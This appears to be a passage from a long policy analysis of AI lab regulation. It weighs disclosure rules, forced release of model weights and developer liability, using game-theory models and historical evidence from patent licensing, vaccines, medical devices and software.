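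The EU requires developers of models with systemic risk to carry out evaluations that reflect the state of the art, but it doesn't name particular tests. This leaves room for new methods, but also for disagreement about which evaluations are sufficient. A simpler measure would be to require every lab to state which dangers on a published list it had not tested for. Customers and regulators could then tell whether a lab had skipped a test or withheld the results.

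Outside auditors can look for dangers that a lab would prefer not to find. The June House draft would require audits twice a year at OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). An auditor who can run new tests is more useful than one who only checks that the lab followed its own plan. Any capable researcher can test a model with open weights without permission, so a lab that publishes weights has less to gain by not looking for dangers itself. But by the time a researcher finds a danger, the lab can no longer withdraw the model.

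Whistleblower protection helps expose results that a lab knows but does not report. Under SB 53, frontier developers may not stop certain employees from reporting serious dangers or violations of the law. An engineer who saw an alarming result can report it even if managers kept it out of the written record. If the lab cancelled a test, employees have no result to report, but they can tell the state about the cancellation.

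Regulators have to balance publicity against candour for models that stay in-house. A draft of SB 53 would have made developers publish risk assessments of models they used internally, which no major developer was doing in July 2025 (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The final law requires only confidential summaries. Confidentiality makes a bad result less damaging to the lab, so it may encourage more testing and franker reports. But customers, courts and rival labs learn nothing from the summaries, and the public must rely on the state to notice a danger and act on it.

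## Forcing labs to open their models

Disclosure laws let a lab keep its model closed, but advocates of forced openness want governments to go further. Under compulsory licensing, the owner of a technology must let other firms use it, either free or for a fee the owner cannot set alone. An AI lab might have to give competitors its weights under contract or sell them hosted access on fair terms. A court could instead order a lab that broke the law to publish a model's weights as punishment. Or a legislature could offer labs a legal protection in exchange for open releases, though a lab could decline and stay closed.

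A court or legislature also has to specify what the lab must open. *Unbundling AI Openness* distinguishes between a model's weights, its training data, its architecture (the model's design) and records of how it performs. A company that wants to sell the model to its own customers needs the weights, but a researcher checking whether the model memorised its test questions needs the training data. If a court ordered a lab only to "open" its model, the lab could publish the architecture and withhold the weights and training data.

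### Trading openness for an antitrust exemption

The leading American labs want Congress to exempt some of their cooperation from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. They want to work together against security threats, including Chinese theft of their models and distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model to copy a stronger one. *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, by Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer (Manhattan Institute, October 2026), proposed requiring any lab that claimed the exemption to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model had passed an independent risk evaluation.

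People who want to force labs to open their models give mostly commercial and geopolitical reasons. Developers who want downloadable weights increasingly start with Chinese models such as Qwen or DeepSeek. American labs publish weights irregularly, so a company that builds on an American model cannot plan around the next one. Another reason is price, since any firm with servers can host an open model and competition between hosts pushes the price towards the cost of computing.

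A lab would publish its weights in exchange for the exemption only if the exemption was worth more than what the lab would lose by publishing. Under full liability, the hypothetical lab from the worked example gets $78 million from hosting its model with safeguards and $40 million from publishing the weights, so the exemption would have to be worth more than $38 million. If the lab faced no liability, it would publish anyway, and the exemption wouldn't change its decision.

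It is hard to know how much real labs would value the exemption. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes real concern inside the labs that working with competitors could bring antitrust scrutiny. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) discusses a bill meant to remove that worry. If Congress passed such a bill without conditions, the labs would have no reason to offer open models in exchange. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the labs' request "a ruse". If current law already permits genuine safety work, the exemption would be most useful to labs that wanted to coordinate on something else, such as prices or release dates. Congress would then get open models but weaken competition at the frontier.

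The risk evaluation makes the trade safer than an unconditional order, but it also gives labs a way to avoid releasing their better models. A lab that wanted the exemption without the extra competition could publish a model barely good enough to count as capable, or make little effort to get a better one through the evaluation. Congress could withdraw the exemption from a lab that stopped publishing, but it couldn't recall published weights that turned out to be dangerous.

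*Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues, 2025) proposes that large labs be required to publish small models instead of their biggest closed ones. The small models would be distilled from the closed models and trained in much the same way, and outsiders could examine them and test safety methods on them. A small model would probably help criminals less than the full one, and the lab could keep selling its best product. But some dangerous abilities appear only in larger models, so researchers might find nothing wrong with the small version of an unsafe model.

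### Publication as a penalty

In his first lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in California in February 2024, Elon Musk sought an order that the company keep making its research and technology available to the public. He dropped the suit that June and sued again in federal court in August. By the 2026 trial, he wanted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, removed, among other changes (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). His lawyer still argued that OpenAI had abandoned its commitment to open source (Michigan Public, 2026).

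In May 2026 an advisory jury found that Musk had sued OpenAI too late, and the judge agreed (Tolomia, 2026), so the court never decided whether OpenAI owed the public its models. Musk said he would appeal. His claim depended on whether OpenAI's founders had created a charitable trust in their dealings with him and then broken it (Fortune, 2026). A lab that never promised openness to its donors could not have broken such a trust, so even a ruling in Musk's favour might have had little effect on other labs.

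In an older example from software, programmers discovered in 2003 that a Linksys wireless router ran on Linux, whose licence requires companies that distribute it to share the source code. Cisco, which had recently bought Linksys, published the code, and volunteers used it to write better software for the router. Publication was a good remedy in this case because Linksys had broken the licence by not sharing the code.

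Forcing a lab to release its model would be a poor remedy for most offences it might commit. If a lab hid a test showing that its model could help someone make a pathogen, releasing the model would spread the danger. If a lab trained a model on pirated books, giving the model to everyone would not help the authors. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission chose the opposite remedy for Everalbum, a photo-storage company accused of misleading users about facial recognition, and made it delete the models it had built with users' photos.

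Ordering a lab to publish its model is also a poor substitute for a fine. The order would not hurt the hypothetical lab if it faced no liability. Under full liability, it would cost the lab $38 million and raise the expected harm from $12 million to $80 million. A fine could take the same $38 million from the lab without raising the expected harm.

### Fining labs for staying closed

A government can pressure a lab to open a model without ordering it to. It can fine the lab for keeping the model closed, or exempt only open models from a burdensome duty, as the EU does with part of its paperwork. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) uses game theory to work out when this would succeed.

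The game has two players. A developer owns a general-purpose model with performance *α₀*. A specialist, such as a medical software company, can fine-tune the model to a higher performance, *α₁*. That performance determines how much revenue the two share. The regulator first announces an openness threshold, *θ*, and a penalty, *p*. The developer and the specialist then bargain over the developer's share of the revenue, *δ*. Next the developer chooses an openness level, *ω*, between 0 (no release) and 1 (everything public, with no limits on use), and pays the penalty if *ω* is below *θ*. Finally the specialist decides how much to improve the model.

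The developer's payoff is:

[*εω* + *δ*(1 − *ω*)] × *α₁* − *α₀ω* − *cα₁*(1 − *ω*) − *p* (if *ω* < *θ*)

As the developer opens the model, it gives up its share of the revenue and gains reputation, *ε*, instead. It also pays *α₀ω* to document and release the model and manage the risks of openness. But it spends less on running the model for customers, which costs *c* per unit of performance.

The specialist receives the rest of the revenue and pays for fine-tuning, which is cheaper when the model is more open:

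[1 − *δ*(1 − *ω*)] × *α₁* − (*α₁* − *α₀*)² ÷ *ω* − *cα₁ω*

Its best choice is *α₁* = *α₀* + *ω*[1 − *δ*(1 − *ω*) − *cω*] ÷ 2.

Suppose the developer's share is fixed at 0.5, the reputation gain is 0.1, the operating cost is 0.01 and the threshold is 0.5. A weak model has performance 0.1. If the developer keeps it almost completely closed, the specialist can barely improve it, and the developer gets 0.05 − 0.001 = 0.049, less the penalty. If the developer opens it to the threshold, the specialist raises its performance to 0.286, and the developer gets 0.086 in revenue and reputation gain, or 0.034 after costs. The developer therefore opens the model if the penalty exceeds about 0.015. Opening it raises the specialist's payoff from 0.05 to 0.144.

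A strong model with performance 1 earns the developer 0.49, minus the penalty, if it stays closed. If the developer opens it to the threshold, it brings in 0.356 in revenue and reputation but costs 0.5 to release, a loss of about 0.15. No penalty will therefore make the developer open the model. The developer will pay a penalty of up to 0.49 to keep it closed. If the penalty is higher, the developer will release nothing, and the specialist will lose the 0.5 it was earning.

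| Penalty | Weak model, closed | Weak model, opened | Strong model, closed | Strong model, opened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **0.049** | 0.034 | **0.49** | −0.15 |
| 0.01 | **0.039** | 0.034 | **0.48** | −0.15 |
| 0.02 | 0.029 | **0.034** | **0.47** | −0.15 |
| 0.50 | −0.451 | **0.034** | −0.01 | −0.15 |

Bold type marks the developer's choice. In the last row, the developer withdraws the strong model and gets 0. Under the same penalty, the developer therefore opens the weak model but keeps the strong one closed and pays, although advocates of forced openness care most about strong models.

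This result depends heavily on the assumption that a stronger model costs proportionally more to release, but uploading a file costs very little. If the release cost were zero, the developer would get 0.35 from opening the strong model and would do so once the penalty passed 0.14. A penalty could therefore lead a lab to open a powerful model, but mainly a lab that skipped the work of making the release safe.

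Fixing the revenue share also simplifies the game, because in the paper the players bargain over the share after they know the penalty. In one of the paper's examples, with a weak model and slightly higher operating costs, a threshold of 0.6 and a penalty of 0.05 raise the developer's share from 0.53 to 0.97. The developer opens the model, and both players do better than they would without regulation, the developer by about a fifth.

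Neither payoff includes harm to anyone else. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that a regulator would have to consider safety. A policy that suits both companies could still be bad if people other than the specialist's customers also downloaded the model.

### When openness raises prices

A developer that has to open its model can still change what it charges for related services. For example, Alibaba publishes Qwen's weights and sells access to Qwen on its own cloud. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows how such price changes could make customers worse off.

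The economic model has two periods. In the first, a developer chooses its fee and how open to be, and a customer adapts the developer's AI model for an application. Learning the model's quirks makes it easier for the customer to adapt again later. In the second period, a rival AI model arrives. The customer's experience is a reason to stay, but the information the first developer published makes the rival's model easier to adapt. If experience matters enough, the developer charges a low fee at first so that the customer uses its model heavily and stays. A law requiring full openness makes it impossible to keep the customer, so the developer charges a high fee before the rival arrives.

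Xu and colleagues call the resulting loss an "openness trap", but it is small in their main illustration. There, the strength of learning, *k*, can go up to about 0.267, and the loss occurs only when *k* is above about 0.257. At *k* = 0.26, the openness law raises the first-period fee from 0.5 to 2.5. The customer's adaptation effort falls from 5.4 to 3.1 in the first period and rises only from 13.6 to 14.1 in the second. Total welfare (company profits plus the benefit to users) falls by about 3%. At *k* = 0.21, the developer would have charged the high fee even without the law, which more than doubles welfare. The trap can also disappear if the customer's experience is useful with the rival's model.

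Price increases are therefore a weak general argument against forced openness. But this economic model, like the one by Qiu and colleagues, assumes the developer already has an AI model to sell. A lab that expects to lose control of its next AI model might not train it, and past cases of compulsory licensing offer some evidence on whether that would happen.

### Bell's patents and Germany's

The US government sued the Bell telephone company in 1949, accusing it of monopolising telephone equipment. They settled in January 1956 with a consent decree, a court-approved agreement, that required Bell to license its existing patents free of charge. These 7,820 patents, about 1.3% of all American patents then in force, included those on the transistor. The decree also barred Bell from any business other than telecommunications.

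*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) measured how often other companies' later patents cited Bell's. It compared 4,533 Bell patents with about 70,000 others of the same age, technical field and number of earlier citations. The two groups had similar trends until 1954. Over the next five years, citations of Bell's patents rose 17% more than the comparison suggested they would have without the decree. The increase was 32% among start-ups and individual inventors, but about 6% among large, old companies. Bell had previously charged royalties of 1% to 6% of sales, and small firms may have found it especially hard to negotiate a licence.

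The decree did not produce more innovation in telephone equipment, the market the lawsuit was about. Bell's local phone companies still bought their equipment from Bell's own factory and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else. A rival could use Bell's inventions but had almost nobody to sell to. Forcing an AI lab to open its models could fail in the same way if the lab's main advantage was its computing power or its hold over customers. It might still help companies in other industries that wanted to adapt the models.

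After the First World War, the US government let American firms use chemical patents it had confiscated from German and other enemy owners. It had taken more than 4,500, and from 1919 it licensed 727 of them. In *Compulsory Licensing* (2012), Moser and Voena compared 336 narrow fields of chemistry in which firms received licences with nearly 7,000 in which they did not. Patents by American inventors rose by about 20% more in the licensed fields.

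The full effect took eight or nine years because the patents did not contain everything a manufacturer needed to know. In a 1923 court case, a chemist with degrees from Yale and Columbia tried to make a gout drug from a confiscated German patent and failed. The German company BASF had omitted critical details of its ammonia process from its patent, and American firms needed nearly a decade to reproduce the process. Moser and Voena also found that the chemical company Du Pont gained about four times as much from patents it had licensed itself as from those licensed to others, which suggests that firms learned mainly by making the products.

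The transistor spread faster because Bell taught people to use it. *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* (Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger) found that the use of transistors in new inventions rose sharply after 1952, when Bell's parent company began to license the patents and hold symposia for engineers, and that a later cut in royalties had no further effect.

### Whether the owners invested less or hid more

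After the decree, Bell did less work that built on its own patents, but other companies' work on them increased by more than Bell's fell. Bell also moved its research towards telecommunications, which the ban on other businesses would have encouraged even without the licensing. Watzinger and colleagues think Bell's response was mild because it was a monopoly with regulated prices that allowed it a set rate of return. An AI lab has no such guarantee and might cut back much more.

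Baten, Bianchi and Moser found that invention in Germany rose 28% in fields where American firms had received licences. The Smith School of Business' *When breaking patent rights is good for innovation* reports that companies whose own patents had been licensed to American firms also began to patent more in those fields. Moser attributes this to competition, since firms with new rivals had to come up with something better.

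Both cases are seriously limited as evidence because they concerned inventions that already existed, and the owners had little reason to expect the same thing to happen again. A lab cannot undo its spending on a finished model, so a surprise order does not affect the decision to train it, but a permanent rule does. Suppose a lab can train a model for $1 billion and expects to earn $1.1 billion in its first year and $400 million afterwards. The lab would still recover its cost if it had to publish the weights after a year, but might never do so if it had to publish them on the day of release. The schedule in the Manhattan Institute's proposal therefore matters as much as the duty to publish.

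Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) questions the claim that open weights will eliminate investment in frontier models. It argues that customers will still pay for frontier models if these stay far ahead and valuable, and that customers who switch to cheaper models have decided the difference isn't worth the price. This is a good answer to a lab that complains about a rival's open model, but a weaker one to a lab that must give away its own.

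There is less evidence on secrecy, because researchers count patents, and a company that keeps an invention secret does not patent it. Bell had a motive to delay patents, because it had to license those issued before the decree for free but could charge reasonable royalties on later ones. BASF's omissions came before the confiscation, so they are not evidence of a reaction to compulsory licensing. A lab that feared an order could hide its work more easily than a chemical company could, for example by keeping its strongest model for internal use and offering customers a weaker one.

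### Why weights are not like patents

Patents are public, so anyone could read Bell's before the 1956 decree gave companies permission to use them. Model weights are secret until the lab publishes them, so an order to publish gives everyone access, including people who don't intend to obey the law.

American chemists needed years of practice before they could use German patents well, but someone with enough computing power can run a model the same day they download its weights. The benefits of forcing labs to release weights might therefore come much sooner than they did in chemistry, and so might the misuse. But weights reveal little about how to train the next model. A competitor could sell or adapt the published model and still depend on the original lab for its successor, unless the lab also had to disclose its training data and methods.

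Licensing a model to named companies is closer to the historical cases than publishing it. The court can require those companies to protect the model file and monitor their users. Each extra copy still gives thieves another target, and a licensee could keep its copy after the licence ends. A court could avoid most of these problems by ordering the lab to sell competitors hosted access on fair terms, though they would still depend on the lab they were trying to compete with.

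## What liability did to drugs, vaccines and medical devices

Lawsuits have led American makers of drugs, vaccines and medical devices to do more research in some cases and to leave the market in others. Advocates of developer liability expect AI labs to do more research in response, while defenders of open weights expect them to leave the market. The medical companies that left mostly sold products that earned little compared with the cost of the lawsuits, and greater care often would not have prevented those lawsuits.

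### Childhood vaccines

Until the 1970s, American vaccine makers seldom had to pay for side effects they could not prevent if they had made the vaccine properly and warned doctors of the risks. The National Research Council's *Liability for the Production and Sale of Vaccines* (1985) describes how two rulings by a federal appeals court unsettled this rule. In 1974 the court upheld an award to a girl in Texas who developed polio after a county clinic gave her Wyeth's oral vaccine. Wyeth had sent a written warning with the vaccine, but nobody had passed it on to her parents. Experts had testified that she had probably caught a natural strain of the virus. Three years later the court sided with a mother who had apparently caught polio from her vaccinated child, although the manufacturer had warned the doctor. The Council thought a sceptical lawyer could conclude that manufacturers would have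 to pay for every injury, whatever they did.

In 1976 the government planned to vaccinate nearly all Americans against swine flu. Manufacturers could not buy insurance at a price they would accept, and refused to go ahead without legal protection. Congress therefore made the federal government the defendant in any lawsuits. More than 45 million people received the vaccine, and about 1 in 100,000 of them developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. By the end of 1983 the government had paid claimants more than $73 million, or less than $2 per recipient. The risk that manufacturers refused turned out to be fairly cheap, but they had little time for safety tests and could not have known that.

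Lawsuits over the whooping-cough vaccine multiplied in the early 1980s. Doctors gave it to children in a combined shot called DTP, which also protected against diphtheria and tetanus, and parents blamed it for convulsions and other neurological illness. *What Spurs Production and Innovation in the Vaccine Industry?* (Kim, Demir and colleagues, 2023) reports that suits against three DTP makers rose from 4 to 73 between 1980 and 1984, while the average claim rose from $10.8 million to $46.5 million.

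The price of DTP rose with the lawsuits. In 1975 a dose cost 76 cents, and a dose of DT, the same product without the whooping-cough vaccine, cost 74 cents. The gap stayed small until 1982, but by 1986 it made up almost 96% of the price of DTP. Like an earlier study, *The Effects of Product Liability Exemption in the Presence of the FDA* (Philipson, Sun and Goldman, 2009) treats this gap as the cost of liability, because the whooping-cough component costs very little to make. Some of the gap may have been extra profit for the companies that remained. By 1986 only two still made DTP, and the polio vaccine and the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine had one maker each. Kim and colleagues say companies also left because production costs were rising and the vaccine market was small.

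Congress responded with the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986, which set up a compensation programme that opened in October 1988. People who believe a vaccine injured them must go to the programme before suing the manufacturer, but they do not have to prove that anyone was careless. If their injury is on an official list for that vaccine and appeared within a set time, the programme presumes the vaccine caused it. The programme pays for medical care and lost earnings, and up to $250,000 for pain and suffering or for a death. Claimants who reject its decision can still sue, but they cannot argue that the manufacturer failed to warn them.

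A tax on each dose pays for the awards. At first the tax reflected the expected cost of each vaccine's injuries and was $4.56 for DTP and 6 cents for DT. Since 1998 it has been 75 cents for each disease a dose protects against, so a safer vaccine no longer carries a lower tax.

Victims seem to have done better under the programme than in court. Philipson and colleagues calculate that, adjusted for inflation, the average payment was about $1 million between 1989 and 2009, compared with about $420,000 in the early 1980s. Before the Act, manufacturers spent between $7 and $22 on legal and administrative costs for every dollar that reached a victim. The programme has spent about 6 cents per dollar on lawyers, not counting its own running costs.

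### Prices, safety and supply after the Act

Once the programme opened, the vaccines that had attracted the most lawsuits became cheaper. Philipson and colleagues found that the pre-tax price of DTP, adjusted for inflation, fell by 34% between 1988 and 1995. Prices of the measles, mumps and rubella vaccines fell by 22% to 31%. Prices of DT and the oral polio vaccine, which had much lower expected liability costs, rose or stayed the same, so a general change in the vaccine market probably does not explain the falls.

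The evidence on safety is weaker. Philipson and colleagues compared five childhood vaccines introduced before the programme with eight introduced after it, using reports of suspected side effects from 1990 to 2006. The older vaccines averaged 15.4 reports per 100,000 doses and the newer ones 9.3, a difference that could be due to chance. Nobody checks whether the vaccine caused the reported problem, and the researchers estimated doses from the number of children of the right age. The vaccines also protect against different diseases, so the comparison cannot show how safe the newer ones would have been if their makers still feared lawsuits. A safer whooping-cough vaccine replaced the old one in the 1990s, but its makers may have begun work on it before the Act.

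Philipson and colleagues explain their results by pointing out that the FDA must approve a vaccine before anyone can sell it. Suppose the FDA requires a safety score of 80 out of 100. If fear of lawsuits alone would lead a manufacturer to aim for 60, ending the lawsuits leaves safety at 80 and lowers the price. If the manufacturer would have aimed for 90, ending the lawsuits lets safety drop to 80. Philipson and colleagues think the first case is more common, because drug companies seldom run more trials than the FDA demands. Without a regulator, ending the lawsuits in the first case would lead the manufacturer to lower safety from 60 to whatever its customers insisted on.

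Kim and colleagues collected production figures for 25 types of vaccine from 1980 to 1995. They used a difference-in-differences analysis, comparing the change in output of four vaccines that the Act covered with the change for eleven that neither the Act nor other policies had affected. Annual output of each covered vaccine rose by about 4 million doses more than output of the others, although the increase became clear only after several years. The number of clinical trials did not change measurably.

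Kim and colleagues then applied the same method to Medicare, the federal health insurance scheme mainly for people aged 65 and over. In 1984 it began to cover patients' share of the cost of hepatitis B vaccination for those at risk, and from 1993 it paid for flu vaccination in full. Output of the affected vaccines rose by as much as 20 million doses a year, and manufacturers ran about three more trials of each. They conclude that extra demand raised production by three to six times as much as protection from lawsuits did.

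That ratio compares doses of different products. People need a flu vaccine every year and most childhood vaccines only a few times, so flu vaccine output had more room to grow. Each policy also affected only four types of vaccine, and the study does not compare what the two policies cost. The study still gives some support to Shavell's view that a government should subsidise useful products and leave liability alone.

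### Research spending and lawsuits

Liability gives companies a reason to look for safer designs, but it also reduces what they can expect to earn from a new product. *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) found that the first effect outweighed the second at low and moderate levels of liability. The study compared large American manufacturers in the 1980s, using spending on liability insurance as a measure of risk. At the average level, liability raised research and development, relative to a company's size, by 15%, but at very high levels it reduced innovation. Liability affected research on products more than research on manufacturing processes, as one would expect if companies were redesigning products to avoid injuries.

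The study compares different companies over the same period, so the link it finds could partly exist because companies that launch many new products need more insurance. It is also hard to say which side of the turning point an AI lab would be on. Claims over bad medical advice might be moderate for a large lab, while a single disaster could cost more than the lab is worth.

Another comparison suggests that liability can encourage research. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, cite their earlier finding that patents on medical devices fell in states that limited lawsuits against doctors. Doctors who worry about being sued presumably want equipment that reduces the risk of injury, and manufacturers develop it.

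The 2024 study examines lawsuits that patients brought against the manufacturers themselves. It follows 45 leading device makers from 1995 to 2020. Sixteen of them faced large groups of lawsuits, with more than 215,000 cases in total. The lawsuits lasted about seven years on average, and during that time a defendant was about 40% less likely to apply to sell a new device in the same product category as the one in the lawsuits. Competitors in that category also slowed down, but by less. The defendants kept patenting at the same rate, launched as many products in other categories as before, and recovered soon after the lawsuits ended. Devices they introduced during or after the lawsuits had fewer and less serious reported problems than earlier ones.

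A device maker facing lawsuits may delay a safer version because the plaintiffs' lawyers can present a redesign as evidence that the old version was defective. An AI lab facing lawsuits over one model could have the same worry about releasing a safer one.

Between 1999 and 2019, the FDA kept some reports of device problems, covering about 100 product categories, in a database it did not publish. Galasso and Luo also found that whether reports were public substantially affected the likelihood of a lawsuit. This finding supports the idea that a disclosure law could change an AI lab's decisions indirectly, by increasing the damages it expects to pay.

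### The suppliers who stopped selling

The clearest case of companies leaving a market began with an artificial jaw joint. Vitek, the leading American manufacturer, went bankrupt in June 1990 after surgeons found that its implants were breaking up inside patients. Many patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied a plastic for the implants. According to *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019), each implant contained about five cents' worth of the plastic, and DuPont had earned only a few thousand dollars from them in total. DuPont faced 651 lawsuits and won every case that went to trial, but its defence took ten years and cost more than $40 million.

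Patients with silicone breast implants sued the suppliers of silicone in the same period. Suppliers had long relied on device makers to decide whether the materials they bought were suitable. In January 1993 DuPont announced "a very strong presumption against sales to customers making permanent implants", in a letter that Galasso and Luo reproduce. It would supply makers of temporary implants only under special contracts, but it did not change its policy for devices that are not implanted. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers said they were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits.

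Galasso and Luo use a simple model to explain why a supplier might refuse to sell rather than raise its price. Suppose the most that implant makers would pay for a unit of plastic is spread evenly between $0 and $1, and the plastic costs nothing to make. The supplier earns most by charging 50 cents, and half of the implant makers buy. If each sale brings 40 cents in expected legal costs, the best price is 70 cents and only 30% buy. Once the legal costs reach $1, no price that implant makers would pay earns a profit. The supplier leaves the implant market but keeps selling to car makers and textile firms, so it has almost as much reason as before to invent new plastics.

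To measure the effect on implants, Galasso and Luo examined more than 46,000 medical device patents filed between 1985 and 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants because patients' fears or lawsuits against the manufacturers could have directly discouraged research on them. After 1990, patenting of other implants fell by 36% relative to devices that stay outside the body or serve other purposes. In their preferred estimate, applications to sell the riskiest kinds of implant fell by about half by the same comparison. Patents on the plastics did not fall, even at DuPont.

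Other evidence suggests that the shortage of materials largely caused the fall in patenting. Patenting fell more among American companies than among foreign ones, which could more easily buy from suppliers outside the United States. Hospital records show no significant drop in the number of implant operations, so demand had probably not collapsed.

In 1998 Congress passed the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act. It protects companies that supply raw materials for implants, as long as the material is not defective and the supplier has no part in designing or making the implant. American implant patenting returned to its earlier level, relative to other devices, within about five years. Device makers had also found new suppliers by then, so the Act may not fully explain the recovery. Patenting did not rise above its earlier level afterwards, which suggests that companies had lost inventions and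 not just postponed them. Galasso and Luo estimate the loss from four kinds of implant at $4.1 billion a year or more, without fully counting the injuries that some of the missing devices might have caused.

### Withdrawn products and the wider record

Drug companies often cite Bendectin, a treatment for nausea in pregnancy. Jaffe (1994) recounts in *Regulation, Litigation, and Innovation in the Pharmaceutical Industry* that more than 30 million pregnant women took it and no sound study linked it to birth defects. Nearly 1,700 people still sued the manufacturer, which won almost every case that went to court. But by 1983 it was paying $18 million a year in legal fees and insurance on sales of $20 million, and it withdrew the drug. Jaffe, a physician in the industry, doubted that any company would develop a replacement, but the FDA approved a drug with the same active ingredients in 2013,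 30 years after Bendectin left the American market.

Bendectin, DTP and the jaw implants strongly suggest that lawsuits can remove useful products from sale. But the industry naturally remembers such cases, and a list of withdrawals doesn't show how common they were. Garber (2013) reviewed the evidence more widely for the research organisation RAND in *Economic Effects of Product Liability and Other Litigation*. He found no empirical evidence that harmful effects, such as fewer products and higher prices, were ubiquitous or outweighed the benefits of drug liability. Nearly all the plausible examples of lost products or higher prices dated from before 1990, although large groups of patients kept suing drug companies through the 1990s and 2000s.

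Garber concluded that nobody could determine whether liability does more good than harm. In his view, liability discourages companies from hiding safety information from the FDA and doctors, but it also encourages them to add warnings that do not help patients.

Jaffe partly agrees. He thought that, because of FDA approval, liability influenced drug research much less than medical need did, and that the lawsuits clustered around a few products. In one study of federal cases, 60% of those against the industry concerned two products, Bendectin and the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device. A company deciding whether to launch a drug therefore faces a small chance of an enormous bill, which is hard to insure against even if most products never attract a serious lawsuit.

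Patients also don't always lose when a product is withdrawn. Merck took the painkiller Vioxx off the American market in 2004 and later agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle claims from patients who had heart attacks or strokes while taking it. A count of withdrawn products would treat Vioxx and Bendectin as the same kind of case.

### What carries over to AI models

Galasso and Luo name AI as a field where suppliers might withdraw as DuPont did, because harm is hard to predict and many of the companies building on the technology are small start-ups. Like DuPont, a lab that publishes weights provides a general-purpose component to companies it may never deal with, often earning nothing from each user. If a start-up's product injures people and the start-up goes bankrupt, the lab may be the only defendant with money.

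A lab deciding whether to publish a model's weights would have a harder choice than DuPont, which could refuse to sell to implant makers and keep its other customers. The lab cannot exclude one kind of user once the weights are public, so fear of lawsuits over one dangerous use could lead it to withhold the weights from everyone.

But DuPont could not have made Vitek's jaw joint safe, because it sold an ordinary plastic and Vitek designed the implant. A lab designs the model and can remove some dangerous knowledge before release. If the model itself can guide someone through making a pathogen, the lab's position is closer to Vitek's than to DuPont's. A law like the 1998 Act would therefore suit cases where another company builds an unsafe product on a sound model, but would apply poorly to dangers in the model itself.

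The vaccine results depend even more on circumstances that AI lacks. Vaccine prices fell without a clear loss of safety in an industry where the FDA had to approve every product. No American regulator approves AI models in this way, and Philipson and colleagues' theory implies that reducing liability without such a regulator can leave the public worse off. The government testing in the draft SAFE AI Act would strengthen the case for limiting liability if the tests covered the danger in question and required more care than labs already took. The Supreme Court made a similar distinction for medical devices in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), when it blocked many state lawsuits over devices that had passed the FDA's strictest review, and lawsuits over those devices then declined.

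Drug companies can also withdraw a dangerous product, as Merck did with Vioxx, but labs cannot recall published weights. Liability for open models therefore has to work mostly through the risks a lab expects before release. The swine flu episode suggests that companies can judge such risks badly when a product is new.

When a medicine causes harm, the person harmed is usually the one who took it, apart from rare cases such as the mother who caught polio from her child. Patients and doctors can weigh the benefits against the risks, and medical records usually identify the product. The vaccine programme relies on those records to establish which vaccine a claimant received and when. A similar fund for victims of cyberattacks would often have no record of which model the attacker used. The government could pay for the fund by taxing each use of a hosted model, but there is no sale to tax when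 someone downloads free weights.

The medical studies measure prices, patents, doses and new products, not a choice like the one between hosting a model and publishing its weights. The maker of Bendectin could not supervise everyone who took the drug, so its main alternative to paying for the lawsuits was to stop selling it, but an AI lab can stop publishing weights and still sell access to the model. The medical record therefore gives more reason to expect heavy liability to reduce open-weight releases than to make labs withhold their models entirely.

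## What liability and disclosure rules did to software

Model weights resemble software more than medicine, because anyone can copy software at almost no cost and its developers often never learn who uses it. But American courts have rarely made software makers pay for harm, so software mostly provides evidence of how companies and volunteers behave when they expect little liability. There is better evidence on disclosure, from studies of security flaws and stolen data, and on the cost of complying with European rules.

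### Why software makers seldom pay

Most software licences supply the program "as is" and limit what users can claim. In *Mortenson v. Timberline* (2000), a construction company had used a program with a bug and submitted a bid $1.95 million too low. The seller already knew about the bug, but Washington's Supreme Court still enforced the licence, which limited any claim to the price of the software.

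People who never accepted a licence face another obstacle, the economic loss rule. Someone who has lost only money, with no injury or damage to property, usually cannot sue for negligence or product liability. Most software failures cause losses of this kind. If a payroll bug delays wages for a week, for example, workers may have to pay overdraft fees but suffer no injury or property damage.

Courts protect companies less when their faulty code injures someone. In 2013 an Oklahoma jury awarded $3 million against Toyota over a crash that killed one woman and injured another, after an expert blamed the software controlling the car's throttle. Companies may also lose protection if they are very careless. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Delta Air Lines put its losses at $500 million, and in May 2025 a Georgia judge let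 it pursue a gross negligence claim against CrowdStrike.

Low liability helps volunteers most, because a programmer who gives code away could hardly insure against claims from every company that might use it. Standard open-source licences therefore disclaim all liability. According to the Eclipse Foundation's *Open Letter to the European Commission on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2023), open source makes up more than 70% of the software in Europe's digital products. Companies also choose open source because it is free and they can alter it, so low liability explains only part of its success.

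The effect on security is harder to measure, because nearly all software makers were protected from liability and researchers have no liable group to compare them with. But some neglect was obvious. In 2014 researchers found Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL that let attackers read passwords and encryption keys from web servers. Much of the internet relied on OpenSSL, a free program, but the project had been receiving only about $2,000 a year in donations. Making its few developers liable would not have given them money for testing, and might have led them to quit. The companies that used OpenSSL could have had a reason to pay for testing if they had been liable for its flaws.

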